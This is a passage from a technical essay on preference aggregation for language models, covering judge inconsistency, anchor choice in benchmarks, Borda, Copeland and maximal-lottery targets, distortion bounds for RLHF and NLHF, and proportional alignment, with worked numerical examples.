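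| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, any inconsistency | GPT-4 Turbo, strict cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, any inconsistency | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strict cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| A well ahead, B and C close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| A and B close, C well behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

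With GPT-4 Turbo judging three closely matched models, 23 of 805 prompts (2.9%) produced strict cycles, compared with the 25% expected from pure guessing. The judge was sensitive to position on 588 prompts, meaning that at least one preference flipped when the two answers swapped places. These prompts produced 22 of the cycles, and the other 217 produced one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate of strict cycles does not make it a good judge, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Position affected its preferences on more than 96% of prompts, and averaging its preferences over the two orders left most pairs close to a tie. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided many of the remaining pairs.

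In the closely matched set, asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before choosing made it less sensitive to position overall but also produced more cycles. The number of prompts with no flips rose from 217 to 301, while the number of strict cycles rose from 23 to 47.

Cycles could also arise if one model mixes several rankings that are each consistent, as the first section described for a single annotator. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a language model may follow one ranking in some samples and a different one in others.

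### Anchors that win too often

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared 22 models in every possible pair on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Of these prompts, 500 are difficult, mostly technical questions and 250 are for creative writing. Five AI judges compared every pair on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The study produced 23 rankings for each judge, one from all the pairs and 22 that each used a different model as the only anchor.

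Kendall's correlation measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the round-robin ranking and disagreed with it on 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst was o3, with a correlation of 0.818 and 21 disagreements.

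OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the set and the worst anchor for every judge.

| Judge | Correlation with best anchor | Correlation with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 |

Very weak anchors also tended to do badly, and models from the middle of the ranking did best. A smaller test of 11 models on AlpacaEval showed a wider spread. The two best anchors, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, each had a correlation of 0.964 with the round robin, while Falcon 40B had 0.600. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the family that supplies AlpacaEval's usual anchor, had 0.891 and 0.782.

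An anchor provides no information about the order of two models if it beats both or loses to both. Suppose k of the other 21 models beat the anchor on a given prompt and the rest lose to it. The results separate k(21 − k) of the 210 pairs among those models. That is 110 pairs if k is 10, 20 pairs if k is 1, and none if k is 0. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so as an anchor it separates no pairs on those prompts.

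The judges also rated each win as slight or clear, which recovers some information. Even so, two models got different results against o3 only 45% of the time, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model does better on 55% of the prompts where the two differ, 617 such prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting its lead at the 5% significance level. Getting that many requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

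### Noise or a different order?

An uninformative anchor makes rankings less reliable even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose the true scores of two models differ by 0.2, and the anchor's score lies halfway between them. Their win rates against the anchor are 52.5% and 47.5%. If the results are independent, a test with 750 prompts ranks the two models correctly about 97% of the time. Now suppose the anchor is much stronger, with a score 3 points above that midpoint. The win rates become 5.2% and 4.3%, and the chance of a correct ranking falls to about 79%. Enough prompts would reveal the same true order with either anchor.

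When preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, as in Example 1, the anchors G and R rank the responses differently however many prompts are used. A developer can fix the first problem with a larger benchmark or a better-matched anchor, but fixing this one requires deciding which opponents should count.

Neither study fully separates these causes. On AlpacaEval, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can reach 1.8 percentage points, so noise probably explains some of the changes in rank that Xu and colleagues found. Don-Yehiya and colleagues assume that transitivity holds well enough once they average over the whole benchmark. They also varied the number of prompts and compared the resulting rankings with people's rankings of the same models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor agreed with people almost as well as the round robin did once there were about 600 prompts.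 With o3 as the anchor, agreement was still far lower even at 750 prompts, but the gap could still be noise, since fewer than half of the comparisons with o3 are informative.

A direct test would split the prompts into two halves and check whether switching from one anchor to another changes the results for the same models in both halves. Differences due to chance would mostly not repeat.

The choice of anchor had a large effect, at least as large as the choice of judge, although benchmark designers usually put much more effort into choosing the judge. Across the five judges, the round robin's correlation with people's rankings ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a difference of 0.181. With the same judge, changing the anchor made a difference of between 0.181 and 0.305.

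### A round robin also has a pool

Both groups of researchers treat the round robin as the better ranking. On AlpacaEval, after an adjustment for answer length, it agreed slightly better with the human ranking than the usual anchor did, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.863 compared with 0.821. With 20 models, that is a difference of four pairs out of 190.

A model's rank in a round robin still depends on its opponents. The Bradley–Terry scores rank models by their Borda score against a uniform pool of the entrants, by the theorem on reward fitting. Adding copies of one model can therefore change the order, as clones did in Example 1.

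Real contests also contain near-copies. In the Arena-Hard study, nine of the 22 models came from OpenAI, including two versions of o3 Mini, and another five came from the Qwen family. Traits that do well against OpenAI's models therefore strongly influence the result. The correlations of 0.957 and 0.818 measure how closely an anchor reproduces this average, which may not match what people prefer. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the round-robin ranking had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human ranking. Six single anchors did better, and the highest was Qwen3 32B at 0.581.

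The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena or Arena), where visitors choose between two anonymous answers to their own prompts. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to these votes, without a fixed baseline. The scores are a useful record of people's choices, but they still depend on which models the site pairs and which prompts visitors enter.

Xu and colleagues also tested a tournament that uses fewer comparisons, placing each new model by comparing it with a few models near its own level. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 takes about five sets of comparisons instead of 20, and the final rankings agreed with people's rankings about as well as those from the full round robin did. Close opponents are more informative, for the reason above. But strong and weak models face different opponents, so the scores need not follow the Borda order for any single pool.

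### Sixty-four responses to one prompt

Training and response selection deal with individual responses rather than whole models. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among 64 responses that an 8B Llama model wrote to the same prompt. For each of the 2,016 pairs, a learned preference model estimated the probability that one response would be preferred to the other. One method picked the response with the highest Borda score. The other, Best-of-Nash, computed a maximal lottery over the 64 responses and drew a response from it.

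In 73.8% of samples, the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner, so the two methods agreed. The other 26.2% may include both samples whose Condorcet winner was not the Borda winner, as in Example 1, and samples with no Condorcet winner.

The two methods had similar win rates on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Single random response | Borda winner | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
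| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Selecting from 64 responses raised the win rate by 10 to 25 points, while the choice between Borda and Nash changed it by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Each dataset had only 100 test prompts, so a one-point gap means one more win and one fewer loss. Best-of-Nash did better each time, but the gaps are too small to show that it is reliably better.

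The test also had its own baseline, a fixed reference answer from the dataset. A separate AI judge compared each chosen response with that answer, so these win rates are against a single opponent. A maximal lottery, which is designed to avoid losing to any opponent, has no special advantage in such a test. A better test would also measure each method's win rate against its strongest opponent among the 64.

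In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same HelpSteer2 data, starting from the same language model. Choosing the highest-reward response out of 128 gave a win rate of 64%, and Best-of-Nash with the preference model gave 68%. Both the learned model and the selection rule changed here, but switching only the rule from Borda to Nash had gained just 0.9 points on the same dataset. This suggests that the type of learned model accounts for more of the difference, although the two experiments used different preference models.

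The 73.8% figure is based on the preference model's estimates. No panel of annotators compared all 2,016 pairs for any prompt. Condorcet winners would be more common in the estimates than among people if the model smoothed over real disagreements, and less common if its errors were erratic.

### Why random preferences are a poor guide

Random preferences would give a very different result. If the majority preference between each pair of responses were an independent coin flip, the probability that one of n responses beats all the others would be n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than one in 10¹⁷ for 64 responses.

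That model lets individual annotators have inconsistent preferences. Liu and colleagues instead assume that each annotator has a complete ranking. The chance of a Condorcet winner still approaches zero as the number of responses, n, grows, but much more slowly. Under the same assumptions as their result on cycles in the first section, they prove that the chance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, and that the rate approaches 1/n with many annotators.

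The measured rate of 73.8% does not contradict the theorem, because real annotators share tastes and respond to differences in quality. Many of the judgments used to train the preference model reflect those differences.

Small samples can make cycles look more common than they are. *Game Arena* (2026) analysed 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, between eight language models. The full results contained no cycle, but random samples of 1,000 games contained an average of two. With samples as large as the full dataset, the average fell to 0.05. These are game results rather than preferences, but sampling error affects pairwise majorities in the same way.

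In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) divided Arena-Hard judgments into 3,600 small sets, each with seven models and five questions, and looked for the ranking that made the observed preferences most likely. In sets with a cycle of three models, the gap between their method's ranking and the best possible one was 44% smaller than the gap for the Borda ranking, so the choice of ranking rule matters there. The same caution applies, however, because each set has only five questions and many of the cycles could disappear with more data.

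Cycles also become common when the "voters" are criteria that conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length, and treated three of the measures at a time as voters. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. This was not a difficult threshold to meet, because there were 20 ways to choose the three measures and many ways to choose three models. Still, the cycles reflect real differences between models, such as one being accurate but slow and another fast but inaccurate, rather than annotators' errors. The HelpSteer2 cycles in the previous section arose in the same way, with five attributes as the voters.

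### Cycles among people

Human votes on whole models seem to have a clearer winner. In an early set of votes from Chatbot Arena, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that a majority preferred GPT-4 to each of the other selected models, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The votes violated stronger forms of transitivity, which also restrict the size of the margins, so the Bradley–Terry model did not fit exactly.

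A clear overall winner can hide disagreement between groups. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied later votes from the same site. Across all the votes, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then split the votes into four groups by prompt language and looked for the lottery with the highest win rate in its worst group. This lottery was spread across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Gemini would have been the only choice if it had beaten every rival in every group, so in at least one group voters did not prefer it to every other model. People who write in different languages may also ask for different things, so the result does not show whether the people or their prompts caused the difference.

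These votes compare models across many topics, so they can't show how often people's preferences form cycles over answers to one contested question. Cycles do occur in human preferences outside AI, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as a real-world example. A useful measurement for contested questions put to a language model would need at least three answers to the same prompt and many judgments of every pair. The datasets in *Diverging Preferences* have only two answers per prompt.

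The two running examples show how many annotators this takes. Suppose researchers draw a separate random panel of annotators for each of the three pairs and record each panel's majority preference. The table gives the probability that the three majorities form a cycle.

| Annotators per pair | Example 1 (no cycle in the population) | Example 2 (cycle in the population) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
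| 5 | 22% | 36% |
| 25 | 13% | 58% |
| 101 | 2% | 83% |

With five annotators per pair, the two populations are hard to tell apart. A survey of many prompts could find a cycle rate above 20% even if every prompt resembled Example 1. With 101 annotators per pair, the difference is clear, although the panels would still miss the cycle in Example 2 about one time in six. The hardest pair is Z against X, which splits 55 to 45, and getting the right majority on it 95% of the time takes about 270 annotators.

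## What each target guarantees

Developers rarely know whether preferences on a given prompt form a cycle, so it matters what each target guarantees for every population. The table compares idealised versions of the targets, assuming exact preference probabilities, independently drawn pairs, an unrestricted reward model, no KL penalty and no ties between different responses.

| Property | Borda | Copeland | Maximal lottery |
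|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses a Condorcet winner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Respects unanimous preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by exact clones | No | Only if there is a Condorcet winner | Yes |
| Stable when near-clones appear | No | No | No |
| Independent of the opponent pool | No | Only if there is a Condorcet winner | Yes, for a given set of responses |
| Uses the size of margins | Yes | No | Only in a cycle |
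| Represents groups in proportion | No | No | No |

Unanimity holds for all three targets because individual rankings are consistent. If everyone prefers F to H, anyone who prefers H to a third response also prefers F to it. F does at least as well as H against every other response and beats H directly, so it has higher Borda and Copeland scores. A maximal lottery never produces H, because a lottery that did would lose to the same lottery with F in place of H.

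A restricted reward model can break unanimity, and leximax Copeland is one remedy. Hollender and Kraiczy show that fixing the length of a linear model's weight vector can be enough to break it, even with one annotator. Suppose an annotator gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator ranks the first response highest, then the third, then the second. If the model's weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that separates the first response from the other two. The model then ranks the third response below the second, contrary to the annotator's preference.

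Exact clones change Copeland winners only when there is a cycle. In Example 2, an equal pool gives a three-way tie, and duplicating Y puts X first. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-clones, however close, can change even a maximal lottery. Suppose V beats W by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always picks V. Adding a paraphrase of V that beats V and loses to W by the same margin creates a cycle with equal margins, and W's probability jumps from zero to a third. Such jumps happen only when responses are nearly tied. If the original lottery is unique, a close enough copy barely changes the combined probability of a response and its copy.

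The weighted loss for clones makes Borda scores stable, but it requires choosing how to measure similarity between responses. Its guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually between similar responses, so it does not cover majority labels, which flip when the share of people preferring a response crosses 50%.

Maximal lotteries also lack monotonicity, the property that moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes that response less likely to be chosen. Kim and colleagues list this as a difference from Borda. The population below has the same preference table as Example 2.

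**Example 2 with different rankings**

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | X | Y | Z |
| 1 | X | Z | Y |
| 4 | Y | Z | X |
| 5 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

If the last two annotators move X above Y, X's win over Y grows from 14–6 to 16–4 and no other margin changes. X's probability falls from 2/7 to 2/9. Y becomes a worse choice because it loses to X by more, so more probability goes to Z, the only response that beats X.

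### The theorem on merged groups and variants

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both of these properties:

- **Population consistency:** if two separate groups of annotators would each accept the same policy, the merged group accepts it too.
- **Composition consistency:** suppose every annotator ranks certain responses next to each other, as variants of one answer. Neither the number of variants nor people's preferences among them affects the probability of any other response. The variants split their combined probability as they would if they were the only responses available.

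Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency because the merged group's win rates are averages of the two groups' win rates. A policy that scores at least 0.5 against every response in each group therefore also does so in the merged group. Maximal lotteries also satisfy composition consistency. If X in Example 2 comes in a long and a short version, and 12 of the 20 annotators prefer the short one, the short version gets all of X's 2/7 probability, and Y and Z keep theirs.

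Borda is population consistent, but clones break its composition consistency. Copeland fails both, and Example 2 shows how it fails population consistency. With an equal pool, X, Y and Z tie, so X is an acceptable choice. Suppose five annotators join, three who rank X, Z, Y and two who rank Z, X, Y. These five would choose X on their own, but in the merged group of 25, Z wins because it beats both X and Y by 13 votes to 12.

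Brandl and colleagues also prove that no rule can have both properties if it only selects responses and never specifies probabilities. Their theorem assumes some milder conditions, for example that ties are rare and that the rule's output does not jump arbitrarily as the population changes. They represented voters as fractions of a population. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters, but the result still requires an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy both properties, though whatever they choose is approximately a maximal lottery.

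*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that maximal lotteries also satisfy agenda consistency, so discarding responses that a lottery never uses leaves it a valid choice. Brandl and colleagues report that nobody can manipulate the result of a maximal lottery through strategic voting when there is a Condorcet winner. In Example 1, by contrast, the three annotators who favour B could manipulate the Borda result.

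The theorem's definition of a variant fits language models poorly. It requires variants to be adjacent in every annotator's ranking, but paraphrases rarely are. Most paraphrases are therefore near-clones, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why comparisons cannot reveal intensity

None of these properties measures how satisfied people are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study average utility. They assume that annotator i gets a utility uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 from response y, and prefers y to y′ with probability

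σ(η · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′)))

All annotators have the same sharpness η. At η = 4.6, an annotator who gets 1 from one response and 0 from the other picks the better one 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, the annotator picks the better one 61% of the time.

The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the method's policy)

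A distortion of 2 means that the policy always achieves at least half of the highest achievable utility. No method can guarantee a distortion of 1, because the choice probability is a nonlinear function, σ, of the utility gap. A tenfold increase in the gap, from 0.1 to 1, raises the probability only from 61% to 99%.

Suppose 19% of annotators get utility 1 from a response S and 0 from any other, while the remaining 81% get 0 from S and 0.1 from any other. The minority nearly always picks S and the majority rejects it only 61% of the time, so S wins almost exactly half of its comparisons against every other response. The other responses also split evenly among themselves, so the comparisons can't be used to identify S, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. With many responses to choose from, any method that uses only these comparisons will usually miss S and deliver less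 than half the available utility.

Shrinking the majority's utility towards zero, and adjusting the size of the minority to keep the votes even, gives a lower bound on distortion of

(η/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵑ) / (1 − e⁻ᵑ)

This bound is about η/2 when η is large and 2.34 when η = 4.6. It applies to every method if each annotator supplies one comparison. With more comparisons per annotator, it still applies to Borda, maximal lotteries and other rules that rarely choose a response that loses to all others.

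The bound gets worse as annotators make fewer mistakes, because mistakes carry information about the strength of a preference. An annotator with a slight preference makes more mistakes than one with a strong preference. If annotators never made mistakes, their choices would show only how they rank the options.

Halpern and colleagues describe ways to collect more information, because a single comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of annotator types. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

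### Distortion of Borda and maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries achieve the lower bound exactly, so no method can have a better worst case when each annotator supplies one comparison. The proof by Gölz and colleagues replaces the curve σ with straight lines. Let L = 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, its average slope between 0 and η, and let U be average utility. For any two responses or policies,

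P(y ≻ y′) − ½ ≤ η · (L · U(y) − ℓ · U(y′))

Let y be the maximal lottery and y′ the policy with the highest average utility. The lottery scores at least ½ against every policy, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore U(best)/U(lottery) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound above.

For Borda, the proof has to compare the winner with the highest-utility response indirectly, using the pool. The winner's score is at least ½, which limits how much better the pool can be than the winner. The winner also scores at least as well as the highest-utility response, which limits how much better that response can be. Each step contributes a factor of L/ℓ, so the upper bound is (L/ℓ)², which is 5.5 at η = 4.6. The researchers also construct populations in which Borda's distortion is about η for large η, so its worst case lies between about η and the order of η². They leave Copeland's distortion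 as an open question.

The same figures apply to leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores to votes. The top model on such a leaderboard could have an average utility about η times lower than another model's. This is a worst case over all possible populations, so it does not predict the loss on a real leaderboard.

### When the policy must stay near the reference

Gölz and colleagues then limit the policy's KL divergence from π_ref and compare the policy with the best one within the same limit. NLHF keeps the same guarantee under this limit. The proof still works because the best permitted policy is one of the opponents in the game. The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, if the comparison is with policies no further from π_ref than the trained one.

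RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η when the training pool consists mostly of responses that the final policy can hardly produce. A small example of this has three responses and η = 4.6.

| Response | Utility for 96% | Utility for 4% | Average utility | Share of pool | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 99% | 50% |

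Almost every comparison involving A or B is against C. B does slightly better than A in these comparisons because it has a few strong supporters, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference model writes only A and B, in equal shares, RLHF with a loose enough limit puts all the probability on B. This gives an average utility of 0.04, when 0.19 was possible. NLHF would choose A, because 69% of annotators prefer A to B. As η grows, the minority needed to put B ahead shrinks exponentially, and B's average utility shrinks with it.

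If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, no function of η limits the damage. Suppose everyone gets 0.2 from response J, 0 from K and 0.5 from M. Half of annotators get 1 from N, and the other half get 0. Developers compare only J with M, M with N, and N with K.

| Comparison | Result at η = 4.6 | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| M against J | M wins 80% | M is 1.38 above J |
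| M against N | Even | M and N are equal |
| N against K | N wins 74.5% | N is 1.07 above K |

K's reward is therefore 0.31 above J's, although K is useless to everyone. If the reference model generates only J and K, RLHF shifts it towards K, and the ratio of the best utility to the utility achieved has no upper limit. Adding the missing pairs at a very low frequency would barely change the rewards. Borda's bound fails here because the responses are no longer compared against a common pool.

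Both constructions are extreme, and the exponential one relies on a training pool very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues do not know how bad RLHF can be when the two are the same, a case closer to training on a model's own responses. The correlated case looks more relevant to current practice, because developers often pair responses from strong models with responses from weak ones.

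### Penalties and imperfect preference models

The table assumed no regularisation penalty, but practical methods nearly always have one. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that regularisation towards a reference policy improves the properties of maximal lotteries. Borda still fails key requirements with regularisation.

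The near-clone example shows how a penalty can help. Suppose the reference model gives W half its probability and gives the other half to V, or to V and its paraphrase combined. At τ = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium keeps W's probability within one percentage point of 50% whether or not the paraphrase is present. Without the penalty, W's probability jumped from zero to a third. But in RLHF the penalty comes after reward fitting, so it cannot remove the pool's influence on the rewards.

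The penalty also weakens some guarantees. In Example 1, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives B 64%, R 31% and G 5%. B is the Condorcet winner but no longer gets all the probability, and G still gets some although everyone prefers R to G.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of game to choose between AI models for a given prompt or user group. It shows that, for a broad class of penalties, the equilibrium is unique and small errors in the estimated preferences change it only slightly. The penalty can include the cost of running each model, so a cheap model can get some of the probability even if a majority prefers a more expensive one.

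Preference models make errors too. Shi and colleagues replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) in the game with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ can represent either a deliberate choice or a model's systematic error. They find exact conditions on Ψ:

- The game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½ and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½.
- If Ψ is continuous at ½, the game is Smith consistent if and only if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t.

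The condition for Condorcet winners is easy to meet, because the model only has to predict which response the majority prefers in each pair. Smith consistency also requires the model's estimates for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1. Several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this.

A small error of this kind can change the equilibrium policy. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 90 to 10, and a fourth response loses to all three by 49 to 51. A model estimates everything correctly, except that it puts the 90% wins at 80% while leaving the matching losses at 10%. An even mixture of the three then appears to win only (80 + 50 + 10)/3, or 46.7%, against itself, while the fourth response appears to win 49% against that mixture. The equilibrium policy for the first player therefore always gives the fourth response,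 even though a majority prefers each of the other three.

The log-odds payoff also meets both conditions, so the ordinary win rate is not the only payoff that gives Smith consistency. The theorem on merged groups is stricter. Brandl and colleagues give the example of cubing every margin, which preserves composition consistency but breaks population consistency.

Shi and colleagues also consider preference matching, which requires the policy to reproduce a target distribution that reflects the diversity of preferences. If preferences split 70 to 30 between two responses, a natural target is to give the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. Any payoff that selects Condorcet winners misses this target, since the policy then gives the first response every time. The researchers prove that dropping the Condorcet requirement does not help in general, because no smooth payoff that can be learned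 from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the target, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

### Giving minorities a share

With two responses and no penalty, Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all always select the majority's choice, even if the split is 51 to 49. Each prompt has its own vote, so if the same people are in the minority on many prompts, they don't get their preferred response on any of them.

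Random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of one randomly drawn annotator, avoids this. In Example 1, it would give B 60% of the time and R 40%. It is population consistent but not composition consistent, and it randomises far more than a maximal lottery. Random dictatorship gives some probability to every alternative that anyone ranks first. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which maximal lotteries gave probability to fewer than four on average.

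Pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information to run a random dictatorship. In the original Example 2, 45% of annotators rank X first, 30% Y and 25% Z. In the version with different rankings, the shares are 45%, 20% and 35%, but the preference table is the same.

Kim and colleagues therefore aim for population-proportional alignment, which requires each response's probability to be at least α times the share of annotators who rank it first. A value of 1 means exact proportionality. Their method uses a simple limit on that share. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every alternative, so the share cannot exceed y's lowest win rate against any single opponent:

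u(y) = the minimum of P(y ≻ y′) over all other responses y′

The policy gives each response y a probability proportional to u(y), which guarantees that α is at least 1/Σ u(y), where the sum is over all responses.

| | u | Resulting policy | Guaranteed α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (R, G, B) | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.40, 0, 0.60 | 1 |
| Example 2 (X, Y, Z) | 0.45, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.39, 0.26, 0.35 | 0.87 |

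In Example 1 the method recovers the first-choice shares exactly. Condorcet consistency would require choosing B every time, so no rule can be both proportional and Condorcet consistent. Kim and colleagues offer a setting that moves the method gradually from proportional shares to always choosing the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

The policy also limits manipulation, since a group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its other preferences. But the proportionality guarantee weakens as the number of responses, M, grows, because no method based on pairwise preferences can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

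Duplicates can also inflate a response's probability. In Example 2, adding an exact copy of X leaves u at 0.45 for both copies, so X's combined probability rises from 39% to 56%. Anyone using the method on sampled text would have to merge duplicates first. The guarantee also depends only on first choices, so it doesn't reflect whether a group finds the other responses tolerable or terrible.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons.

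| Method | Win rate against a uniform mix of films | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional policy | 0.599 | 0.49 |

The win rate favours RLHF because the Borda winner maximises the win rate against a uniform pool. In a test with a 3B language model and invented preferences about colours, the proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the starting model and had an α of 0.09, while DPO won 86% and had an α of essentially zero. On more realistic prompts, the gap nearly disappeared. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 for the proportional version and 0.13 for DPO. GPT-4.1 inferred which group each response suited, and Kim and colleagues think its errors hid part of the difference.

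## When the choice of baseline is a value judgment

Choosing an opponent pool can be a purely technical matter, such as finding the pairs from which a model learns fastest. It can also determine whose preferred answer the model gives. For a given prompt, the choice is a value judgment if all of the following hold:

1. The preferred response changes across defensible pools.
2. The change reflects disagreement between people, not errors in their judgments.
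3. No fact about the quality of the responses settles which pool is right.

### Why each condition is needed

If the same response wins under every defensible pool, nobody gains or loses from the choice of pool. A pool is defensible here if someone can justify it without mentioning which response it favours. A model's current responses qualify, because users would otherwise receive one of them. So do an equal mix of responses from many models, which keeps one developer's style from dominating, and a pool that gives each distinct answer the same share, however often models write it. A pool assembled to make B win does not qualify. People can disagree about which pools are defensible, but once they agree on a list, they can calculate whether the winner changes.

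The condition about disagreement excludes cases where annotators share a standard and some misapply it. In those cases the developer is estimating a single answer, and the best pool is the one that lets them find it with the fewest labels. People who made a mistake tend to change their choice when they see the relevant evidence, whereas people who want different things do not. Developers could abuse this distinction. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether "correcting" people's judgments could become a way to remove inconvenient feedback. A safer rule is to count a judgment as an error only if the annotator agrees that it was one after seeing the evidence.

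Some disagreements about facts remain under that rule. Someone may go on believing that the Earth is flat, but its shape is still not a matter of values, so the last condition is needed too. It also rules out favouring one group of annotators merely because of how often a model writes a response. That frequency is a fact about the model, and it becomes a reason to favour a group only if we add a premise about why frequency should affect whose wishes prevail.

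### One preference table, two prompts

A preference table alone cannot show whether the conditions hold. Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900 in the Gregorian calendar, and five annotators compare these answers:

- R: 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400
- G: 28, with no explanation
- B: 29, because 1900 is divisible by 4

Two annotators know the rule and rank the answers R, G, B. The other three believe that 29 is correct and rank them B, R, G, with R above G because R gives a reason and G doesn't. These are the rankings in Example 1, where R wins under Borda if G makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and B wins if G makes up less.

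The winner depends on the pool, but choosing the pool is not a value judgment here, because 28 is correct whatever the three think. They would change their minds after looking at a calendar. A developer should want R to win, and should check the answers rather than rely on G's share to make that happen.

Hiring more annotators from the same population would make the majority more likely to be wrong. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more than half the time. Here each annotator has only a 40% chance of choosing R over B, so the majority of a panel of 101 would be right only about 2% of the time. Risse also reports that when voters do only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner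 is the option that would best explain the votes if it were the right answer, so even the choice of voting rule is a statistical question when there is a right answer to find.

Now suppose a user writes that their father is dying and has not asked about his prognosis, and wants to know whether to tell him. The annotators compare these answers:

- R: sets out considerations on both sides without a recommendation
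- G: declines to answer and suggests speaking to a doctor
- B: recommends telling him and explains why

Two annotators think a chatbot should not steer a decision like this, so they rank R first and prefer a refusal to a recommendation. The other three want advice, so they rank B first and the refusal last. These are the same rankings as in Example 1. Although all five prefer R to the refusal, which group training favours depends on how often the model that generated the pool refuses. Training favours the group of two if the model refuses a third of the time, and the group of three if it refuses a tenth of the time.

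Both pools are defensible, since each contains what a model would write. More labels or more information would not end the disagreement, because the groups agree on the facts about the father and the answers. R and B can be equally accurate, clear and kind. A model's refusal rate is irrelevant to whether people should get the advice they ask for or be left to decide for themselves.

### The pool as a set of voting weights

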